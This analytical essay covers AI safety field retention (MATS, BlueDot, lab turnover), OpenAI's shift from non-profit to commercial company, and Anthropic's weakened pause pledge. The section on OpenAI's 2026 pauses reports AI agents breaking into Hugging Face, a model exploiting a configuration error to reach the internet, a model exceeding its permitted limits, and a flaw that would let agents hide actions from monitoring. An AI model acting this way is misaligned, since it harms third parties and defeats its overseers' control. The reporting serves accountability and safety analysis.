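MATS has since published a higher figure. When it invited applications for summer 2026, it wrote that 446 fellows had taken part, that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. It didn't explain how it got these figures. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd described the 80% as permanent jobs, but added that some of these people were independent researchers living on grants, typically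 from funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Long-Term Future Fund. A policy change at one large funder could therefore end many of these careers at once.

Most of the 446 fellows also had little time to leave AI safety before MATS gave the 80% figure. If the first four programmes trained about 157 people, roughly two-thirds of the fellows came later and had finished the main programme less than two years earlier. Some may still have been on the funded extension, which almost by definition counts as safety work.

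The 80% is therefore better evidence of how many fellows enter the field than of how long they stay. Suppose 90% of fellows find safety work and 10% of those remaining leave each year. After one year, 81% of all fellows are in the field, and after fifteen years 19% are. If instead 80% find safety work and nobody leaves, the figure stays at 80%. The two cases would look almost the same in a survey of recent graduates.

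MATS surveyed its alumni again between July and September 2025 and received 123 replies, equal to about 28% of the 446. MATS warns that the sample is "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. The low response rate also makes the worst case worse than in 2024. If 80% of respondents were in the field and nobody else was, retention would be 22%.

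This survey should have been the best evidence yet on where fellows go, but its results are inconsistent. According to the text, 50–80% or more of respondents work at an AI safety non-profit or company, depending on the cohort. In the accompanying table, 83–100% of each cohort work at a safety organisation and 50–100% at a frontier laboratory, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Across the 106 people in the table, the totals are about 95% and 81%, so at least three-quarters would have to be in both categories. This is possible if "safety organisation" includes frontier laboratories, but it is still hard to believe that all 18 respondents from the latest cohort worked at a frontier laboratory. MATS probably misclassified some answers, and the table is best ignored.

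Alumni also reported in the survey what they had gained from the fellowship. The most common answer was research or technical skill (32 people), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). A capabilities team would also value most of these.

### Other fellowships and courses

Christopher Clay made the broadest count, collecting 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* He also estimated that about 80% worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. This supports MATS's figure but isn't fully independent of it, because 218 of the 647 were MATS fellows. Clay produced the estimate quickly, with some help from AI tools, and judged by eye which jobs counted as AI safety. He included people still on a fellowship and missed anyone who didn't mention theirs on LinkedIn, which may include people who have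 moved to unrelated careers.

Clay also found that 72 people, or 11%, had gone on to another fellowship. One reader thought this reasonable, because some people need six months of funding and mentoring to change careers and others need only three. But someone who goes from one fellowship to the next may appear to be in the field the whole time without ever finding a job in it.

BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, dealt with non-response better. It offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. About two years later, it sent out a survey and also looked up all 342 online. It found 123 working roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 when they were accepted. That is 36% of the group, though BlueDot reports 37%. BlueDot counted anyone who never finished the course, or whom it couldn't trace, as outside the field, so the figure is more likely to be too low than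 too high, unless BlueDot defined safety work too broadly.

This matches the worst case for MATS only by coincidence. BlueDot accepted three-quarters of its applicants for a course, while MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026. Three or four out of ten trainees like BlueDot's would be working in the field two years later, compared with perhaps eight out of ten like MATS's. Much of that gap may be due to whom each programme admits.

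Most of the 219 people outside the field had probably never entered it, so BlueDot's figure isn't a dropout rate either. We could measure how many established workers leave only from the 18 people who already worked on AI safety, but BlueDot's calculation of 105 newcomers (123 minus 18) assumes all 18 stayed.

Of those 105 people, 85 already wanted to work in AI safety when they applied. BlueDot believes that most of the other 20 would not be in the field without the course. At about £440 a student, the course cost around £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. Recruitment this cheap can be worthwhile even if many recruits leave. If half of the 20 later left, the cost for each one who stayed would be £15,000, which is less than a year's salary.

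BlueDot now advertises more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. If that rate held for all 10,000, 2,500 people would have found such roles, in a field that BlueDot itself puts at a few thousand people. Either the 25% applies mainly to recent courses, or "impactful roles" includes much more than AI safety, or many of these people have since left the field.

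Other programmes mostly measure results on the last day. ARENA runs five-week courses in London that teach machine-learning skills for safety research. It reported that eight participants had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work at the end of its fifth course, including people continuing in work they already did. Participants' confidence that the field was right for them rose from 7.9 to 8.4 out of 10, but Savoie's acquaintances had also been confident. ARENA assessed its two 2026 courses, which had 29 and 26 participants, on whether it had found good people, taught them useful skills, introduced them to the community and sped up their move into AI safety. A course can succeed on all four measures even if most of its participants leave the field within three years.

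An outside evaluator could make such results more credible, but in a small field it is hard to find one without ties to the programme. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin evaluated another training programme at its organisers' request. The assessment discloses that the directors of their firm, Arb Research, were alumni of the camp.

### How long staff stay at the large laboratories

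The best available figures on staff turnover cover whole companies. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate that 80% of employees at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI were still there two years after joining. That is an average loss of about 11%, 12% and 18% a year, respectively. These rates are at least as high as the 10% Dickens assumed for individual effective altruists, but leaving an employer is much less drastic than leaving a movement.

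Many of those who leave go to a competitor. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI. OpenAI lost Jan Leike, who led its team on controlling superhuman AI, but he stayed in the field and now co-leads alignment research at Anthropic.

Company-wide figures can also hide departures among safety staff, who are a small part of the workforce. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, that nearly half of the company's staff working on long-term risks had left within several months.

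Researchers who stay at a company may still leave safety work. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were trying to keep their top researchers with very high pay and strict non-compete agreements. A researcher who moved from a safety team to a capabilities team at the same company would count as retained in SignalFire's data.

### Whether a safety job at a frontier laboratory counts

People in AI safety disagree about whether a MATS fellow who joins the safety team at a frontier laboratory is still contributing to the field, has left it, or is now working against its goals.

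MATS would count her as retained. Kidd gave two reasons for working at the frontier on The Cognitive Revolution. Some research needs the most capable models, such as work on whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. A company could also offer a model slightly less capable than its competitors' but safer, which would leave those competitors no excuse and give governments a standard to enforce. He thought research on the inner workings of models rarely needed the newest ones, so the first reason depends on what the fellow studies. The second depends on customers accepting a less capable product, which Kidd said they currently don't. He also called the race between these companies "very reckless".

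80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that Todd led, appears to judge jobs at AI companies individually. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt describes asking it to stop advertising several of them. It kept most but removed one, a software engineering post on a team handling human data, because the work looked more focused on capabilities than the original advertisement had suggested. By that standard, someone already in the post would count as having left AI safety, perhaps without any change in her own work.

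Remmelt, an organiser of AI Safety Camp, regards even the safety jobs as harmful. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay on the EA Forum, defends this view by arguing that frontier laboratories mainly produce research that makes AI more powerful, that none is on track to make that AI safe, and that recruits who plan to refuse capabilities work misunderstand what the company will want from them. The essay calls joining such research, as a strong default, "one of the gravest mistakes a person can make".

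Part of the case for harm is that safety research can speed up capabilities. Kidd accepted this and even said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, but it also made the models far more useful and attracted investment. Kidd was undecided whether it had accelerated AI unnecessarily, since he thought someone else would soon have developed it.

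If that is the objection, it also applies to safety research at universities and non-profits, because the companies can read whatever they publish. An objection specific to a company's own safety staff needs a further claim, for example that their presence helps the company recruit engineers or reassure regulators, which is plausible but hard to measure.

The choice of view can matter more than the measured rate of leaving. In a hypothetical group of 100 fellows, 55 do safety work outside the frontier laboratories, 25 are on those laboratories' safety teams, 5 have other jobs there and 15 have left altogether. The 5 is close to an estimate by Clay, but the 25 is invented because no reliable figure exists.

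| How to count staff at frontier laboratories | 25 on safety teams | 5 in other jobs | Total for the 100 fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams retained, others lost | +25 | 0 | 80 |
| Everyone lost | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Everyone harmful, each cancelling one safety worker | −25 | −5 | 25 |
| Everyone harmful, each cancelling three | −75 | −15 | −35 |

The last row seems too pessimistic for most jobs. One more engineer at a company that already employs many probably changes less than one more researcher in a field of a few thousand people. The row might be right for an exceptional researcher whose ideas the company would not otherwise have had.

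More money for non-profits could keep more fellows outside these companies and so make the disagreement less important. By Kidd's rough estimates, a junior software engineer at a frontier laboratory earns around $350,000, while FAR AI, a safety non-profit, has paid its research scientists about $100,000–170,000. He said the laboratories pay their safety staff as much as other staff. If so, pay gives fellows a strong reason to join a frontier laboratory but much less reason to switch from safety to capabilities once there.

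### What a proper follow-up would need

No published study seems to trace individuals from safety work into capabilities work. The closest evidence comes from Clay, who told a reader of *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* that he thought about 4.5% of the fellows, or around 30 people, were at frontier laboratories but not on safety teams. Some of them may work in security or policy. If he counted none of the 30 as working in AI safety, they make up nearly a quarter of the fellows outside the field, so these companies could be a major destination for those who leave even though few fellows go there. Clay said his data could help measure retention one, two and three years after a fellowship.

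A better study would start with everyone a programme admitted, as BlueDot's did, and look them up at fixed intervals. It would measure retention from each person's first safety job, so that fellows who never found one didn't count as leavers. It would record each person's employer, team and main task separately, so that readers who disagree about whether to count jobs at frontier laboratories could calculate retention their own way. It would also report how many people it failed to find, and what the retention rate would be if all of them had left.

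Researchers would need a comparison group to learn whether the training made any difference, and MATS could build one from its admissions data. Each mentor or group of mentors ranks the final applicants, and those who just miss an offer go on a waiting list. MATS could compare the last people accepted with the first people on the waiting list, who should be similar in ability and motivation. Some of those on the waiting list will have found another fellowship, which would make the training's effect look smaller than it is.

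One cohort of 120 people would be enough for a useful estimate of how many leave. If 10% left each year, about 59% would remain after five years, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish a 10% yearly loss from a 5% one, which would leave 77%. So few people move into capabilities work that measuring those moves would require combining several cohorts.

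By the end of 2028, at least five years will have passed since the roughly 157 alumni of MATS's first four programmes took part. MATS already knows who they are, so the most time-consuming part of following up with them would be finding the ones who don't reply.

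## OpenAI from non-profit laboratory to commercial company

A MATS fellow who keeps a safety job at OpenAI counts as retained even if the company abandons its mission, so detecting mission drift requires looking at the organisation itself. OpenAI is a good place to start because it has written a lot about its mission and a major funder of AI safety gave it $30 million in 2017.

Outsiders can look for four signs of mission drift: who legally controls the organisation, how much of its staff, money and computing power goes to safety, which public commitments it keeps, and what it does when safety requires a sacrifice. None of these is reliable alone. Legal control is easy to look up, but whoever holds it may be unable to use it. Companies rarely publish how they divide their resources, and they can word a commitment so loosely that nobody could show they had broken it. Sacrifices are the hardest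 sign to fake, but they are rarely called for, and a company may make them for reasons other than safety.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's parent non-profit in September 2026, recommends much the same approach. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

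### The founding statement and the Charter

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that would advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It planned to encourage its researchers to publish their work, and to share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud-computing business, committed $1 billion, but OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. Because it had no shareholders to pay, it had an unusually clear legal obligation to its mission.

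OpenAI was never mainly a safety laboratory, though. In written testimony to Congress on OpenAI's behalf, Clark (2018) said that much of its research was about "pushing the frontiers of AI capabilities" and listed safety as one of several other contributions. A year earlier, OpenAI's new funder, Open Philanthropy, had observed that most of its work was on advancing the state of the art. OpenAI's capabilities work today is therefore not evidence of drift. A fairer test is whether it still develops AI free of commercial pressure and puts safety first when the two conflict.

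In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AI affects society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and said its primary duty was to humanity. It worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

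In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. Few companies have promised anything like this, but OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to AGI. The promise also did not apply if OpenAI thought itself equally close, so no outsider could easily prove that OpenAI had broken it.

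### The capped-profit company of 2019

Less than a year later, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise enough money while serving its mission. It moved most of its employees to a new company, OpenAI LP, which capped investors' returns. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and any returns above it would go to the non-profit.

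TechCrunch pointed out that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after earning $1 billion. The cap would therefore not affect an ordinary successful start-up. It was there in case OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world, which its leaders thought possible.

The non-profit's board kept legal control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. These were real safeguards, but employees now also had a financial interest in the company's growth.

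OpenAI said that its daily work would not change and that it would focus exclusively on new technology, "not commercial products". This described its plans at the time and was not a promise. The company had around 100 people working on capabilities, safety and policy but did not say how many worked on each, so outsiders cannot calculate how the share of staff working on safety has changed since.

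### Superalignment and the board crisis

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* named two features of the company's structure that were meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. One was the Charter's promise to assist others instead of racing them. The other was the cap on returns, meant to remove the temptation to chase unlimited profit by deploying something catastrophically dangerous.

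In July of that year, OpenAI set up Superalignment, a team on controlling superhuman AI led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. This amount was fixed, so its share of OpenAI's total would shrink as the company grew. If the company's capacity grew fourfold every year, 20% of its 2023 capacity would be less than 0.1% of its capacity four years later.

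The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining work to other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI seems never to have published how much of the promised 20% the team received. OpenAI clearly dropped its commitment to the team, but it is harder to tell whether its total safety research shrank.

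Departures point the same way, but the evidence is thin. The only figure is Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half the staff working on long-term risks left. As a former employee he was in a good position to know, but he had also become a critic, and there is no public staff list to check his estimate. Not everyone left by choice. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

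The board had already tested its legal control in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the staff threatened to resign and join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

People still disagree about whether the dispute was over safety, so the dismissal is weak evidence that the board was defending the mission. It is much better evidence that the board had far less power than its legal documents suggested. The directors had the formal power to remove Altman, but they could not do so without losing almost all the staff, who would take their knowledge with them. Many of the staff also held stakes that would be worth far less if the company collapsed. Of the eight directors OpenAI named in March 2019, only Altman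 and Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, are on the non-profit's board today.

### The restructuring of 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the non-profit would keep control of the company, which would become a public benefit corporation, a business that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Keeping the non-profit in charge may have been financially risky. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* cites reports that recent investors could demand $26.6 billion back, plus interest, if OpenAI did not end non-profit control by certain deadlines. But state officials also had power over the deal, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would have chosen on its own.

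OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time.

| | 2015 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit | Capped-profit company under a non-profit | Public benefit corporation under a non-profit |
| Investors' maximum return | No investors | 100 times, for the first round | Unlimited |
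| The non-profit's financial share | Everything | Everything above investors' caps | 26% of the shares, and possibly more after 15 years |

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

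Removing the cap was probably the most expensive change for the non-profit. Altman defended it in a letter quoted by Obsolete, saying the cap had made sense when there might be one dominant AGI project. Ignoring dilution by later share issues, an investor who bought in at a valuation of, for example, $3 billion would reach the 100-fold limit at $300 billion. A 26% stake worth $130 billion implies a valuation of about $500 billion. OpenAI therefore removed the cap at roughly the point where the cap might have begun to redirect money from the earliest investors to the non-profit.

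After nearly a year of negotiations, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for several terms. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before making major changes to its governance.

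On paper, this is stronger protection than the Charter gave, because it involves public officials and not just OpenAI's judgement. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people meant to put the mission first also oversee the business. OpenAI agreed that a second director, besides the safety committee's chair, would serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement, since TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he will attend the company's board as a non-voting observer.

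### Changes of wording

Much of the press coverage of OpenAI's drift has been about the removal of the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings, which American non-profits submit yearly. According to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, the company dropped the word when it restructured. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings and found that the one for 2024 replaced several sentences with one about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The new sentence mentions neither safety nor freedom from the need for financial returns.

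This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the new sentence essentially repeats the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, written when OpenAI was still entirely a non-profit. The removal of the words about financial returns may be stronger evidence, since it matches the change in the company's structure.

OpenAI has also altered a historical document. On the day of the launch, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) copied the press release, which included a hope that people would share AI as widely "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words from OpenAI's website. The version on the website today reads "as possible", without "safely". The edit has no legal effect, but anyone using a company's own archive to measure its drift should look for copies made at the time.

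The promise to assist a rival matters more. In April, Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded competitor, because its new principles did not repeat the promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the promise intact, so it is unclear whether the promise still holds. A promise about the final stage of a race is easy to make while that stage is far away. But by September, according to Christiano, OpenAI was predicting that it might be able to automate AI research fully within 18 months, so the promise was becoming relevant just as OpenAI left it out of its principles.

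In 2023, OpenAI cited two features of its structure as reasons to trust its incentives. One no longer exists, and the other is missing from its latest principles. By OpenAI's own standard, this is the best documentary evidence of drift.

### A company preparing to sell shares

OpenAI confidentially applied to list on the stock market in June 2026, CNN reported (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). Investors had valued it at $852 billion in March. Musk had lost his lawsuit against OpenAI because he missed the legal deadline, so the case didn't settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. His lawyer planned to appeal.

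OpenAI has not yet gone public. In November, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company would be ready to do so in 2027. According to Perez's *OpenAI president Greg Brockman says company could be IPO ready in 2027* (2026), Brockman added that businesses now provided most of its revenue, up from around 30%. OpenAI was also seeking about $30 billion more from investors, partly in case the listing was delayed, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

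A stock market listing would add pressure without changing who appoints the directors. If the safety committee halted a release, the share price might fall the same day, and thousands of employees and outside shareholders would notice. But the company would also have to publish audited accounts, which might give outsiders a better idea of its spending on safety, though accounting rules don't require companies to report that separately.

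### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI has not always chosen growth over caution when the two conflicted, so its drift has not been entirely in one direction. In July 2026, a group of its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August, according to Axios.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company strengthened its defences during the pause, had teams of agents try to escape them, and fixed the previously unknown flaws the agents found. Training resumed on 1 October. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

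The most impressive decision came later in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was allowed to do. Holding back a finished product that has not yet hurt any customers is better evidence that safety still carries weight than stopping after an attack on another company, which any firm might do for legal reasons. This is particularly true for a company courting investors.

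OpenAI still gave up little, since the September pause lasted less than two weeks and a delayed product can be released later. It also decided for itself when its defences were good enough. METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that evaluate AI safety, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

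The changes to the safety staff that year are less reassuring. In July, head of safety Johannes Heidecke left and the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, placed these changes in a long line of departures and disbanded teams. A merger can bring safety researchers closer to the people building the models, but it can also remove the one manager whose job is to object. Either way, it will be harder to tell how many people work on safety.

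On 1 October, the day training resumed, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not fired them for speaking out. The three dispute this and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. They had been warning colleagues about possible new designs that could make models more capable but harder to understand.

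Whatever the reason for the firings, they may discourage other staff from talking to independent safety researchers. That would weaken outside scrutiny at a time when OpenAI was expanding it in other ways, including the pilot with METR and Redwood. Still, any company would investigate a suspected leak of its most valuable secrets, and outsiders can't judge what the messages contained.

### The company's defence

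OpenAI's main defence is that frontier research needs far more money than donors will give. In 2019 it predicted that it would need billions, and it turned out to need much more. In February 2026 it told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI filed confidentially for IPO as rivals race to market*. The founders' $1 billion would cover about one six-hundredth of that amount. On this view, if OpenAI had stayed purely non-profit, it would have become a small laboratory that others could ignore.

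The second part of the defence is that researchers learn how to make AI safer by working with capable models. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI said its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. The 2026 escape tests partly support this, since OpenAI's agents found flaws that its staff had missed. However, OpenAI needed such strong defences only because it had built such capable agents.

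Critics can accept that a laboratory at the frontier needs vast sums and still ask whether OpenAI should have stayed there. Each company's spending gives its competitors a reason to spend more, which may shorten the time available for safety research at every laboratory. Investors also attach conditions to their money, such as the reported right to reclaim $26.6 billion. The case for staying at the frontier therefore depends on the Charter's premise that one must build frontier AI to have any influence over it. People who accept that premise will see most of the changes since 2018 as necessary for staying relevant, while those who reject it will think the trouble began with the Charter.

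In the same 2023 essay, OpenAI proposed a test of its own, saying that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase. There is no agreed way to measure that ratio, and OpenAI seems to have published no attempt. In September 2026, Christiano thought the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he thought OpenAI could still reduce that risk significantly, and stressed that he was neither endorsing nor criticising its safety practices.

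### What Open Philanthropy's $30 million bought

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the main purpose was to gain influence. Holden Karnofsky, its executive director, would join OpenAI's board, oversee its safety and governance work with one other director, and visit about once a week. He planned to encourage research on alignment and on future policy problems.

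Like the compounding argument, this reasoning favours flexible assets. Open Philanthropy thought it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship with a leading laboratory to be useful in more possible futures than any particular line of research. Its prediction that OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if transformative AI came within 20 years has held up well so far.

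Hoffman (2017) criticised the size of the grant in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculating that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI did not need the money and was really gaining the approval of a respected safety funder. If he was right, the size of the grant understates what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI, because such approval could also attract safety-minded recruits.

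The money probably changed little. It was equal to 3% of the $1 billion that other backers had pledged, and without it OpenAI would most likely have raised funds elsewhere or created its for-profit company sooner. The accusation that Open Philanthropy made OpenAI possible is therefore probably wrong, but the grant also deserves little credit for research that OpenAI would have done anyway. Its value depends almost entirely on what Karnofsky achieved on the board.

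Very little of that is public. He was a director when OpenAI adopted its rules on conflicts of interest and the profit cap, which lasted six years. He may have helped to shape both, but board discussions are confidential. He had left before the 2023 crisis, the hardest test of the board's control, so the seat gave Open Philanthropy no vote then.

Personal ties also complicated the investment. Open Philanthropy disclosed that Christiano and Dario Amodei, then both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Such ties can give a funder excellent information but make it harder to judge impartially whether an organisation is drifting. The Amodeis later left OpenAI and helped found its rival Anthropic.

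The same $30 million would have paid about 200 years of salary at $150,000, roughly what a research scientist at a safety non-profit earns now. Whether that would have been better depends on whether the small field of 2017 could have found that many good researchers and how much one thinks a board seat is worth.

Open Philanthropy said it would consider renewing the grant if OpenAI seemed to be a significant positive force for reducing risks from AI, or if Open Philanthropy's involvement was helping it become one. These were sensible criteria, but the published terms set no minimum for safety staff or computing power and required no public report. A funder making a similar investment today could ask for such minimums and a public report, along with the right to name a replacement when its first director leaves.

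## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and smaller safety organisations

Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several former OpenAI colleagues. They had left OpenAI worried about the dangers of AI, according to CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). They registered Anthropic as a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Like OpenAI, they believed safety research needs the most capable models, so building such models isn't in itself drift. The same four signs are a better test: control, spending on safety, promises kept and sacrifices.

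Anthropic gave up a valuable chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became widely known. Anthropic released Claude the next year, once the gap between it and publicly available models had narrowed.

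Legal control of Anthropic rests partly with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect a growing number of the company's directors, and eventually a majority. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trustees own no shares in the company they oversee, so they don't get richer when it does. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The Trust has never faced a public crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023, so it is unclear whether it could stand up to a chief executive whom the staff supported.

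The trustees have a limited say over safety policy. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the employee responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The trustees can object to a weaker policy and later replace the directors they elect, but they can't veto the policy.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of this policy in September 2023. It sorted AI models into safety levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous pathogens. A model reached level 3 if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Higher levels required stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic could build a model before it could meet the requirements for that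 model's level, it would stop scaling up its models or delay their release.

Under this procedure, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts better training methods, and every three months to catch later improvements. It set the tests to give a warning early enough that effective computing power could still grow sixfold before a model became dangerous. If a model set off the warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

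The only exception was for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that, to avoid a race to the bottom, it would not be acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk just because other companies' models did.

Anthropic wasn't entirely consistent about how firm the pledge was. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pledge perhaps the most notable part of Anthropic's own policy. The original announcement said only that the system "implicitly requires" temporary pauses, but the policy itself used the word "commit", and most readers took it as a promise.

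### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the pledge with two narrower ones. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

Anthropic promises that if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it promises to delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

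Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Such a race is probably the most likely situation, and pausing during one would be especially damaging to Anthropic.

| | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or delay release | Delay only with a clear lead, or if all close competitors are careful |
| Other companies' models are dangerous | No excuse for Anthropic, except in an extreme emergency | Can be part of the case for going ahead, if the board and Trust approve |
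| Money | Plan finances to allow for a pause | No such promise |
| Reporting | Share test results where possible | Publish an overall assessment of risk every three to six months |

Press reports simplified this in different ways. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described the old rule as a promise to stop training unless the company could be certain its AI was safe. The actual policy was less strict, requiring particular safeguards rather than certainty. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that Anthropic would still keep to its original commitments if it had a substantial lead. But Anthropic now requires itself to have a strong argument rather than the original safeguards, and the promise lapses as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant.

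The pledge had also begun to weaken well before 2026. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the second version of the policy had broadened the emergency exception. The broader exception, set out in a footnote, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. In its October 2024 summary of that version, Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

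### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that one company can't make AI safe by stopping. If it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

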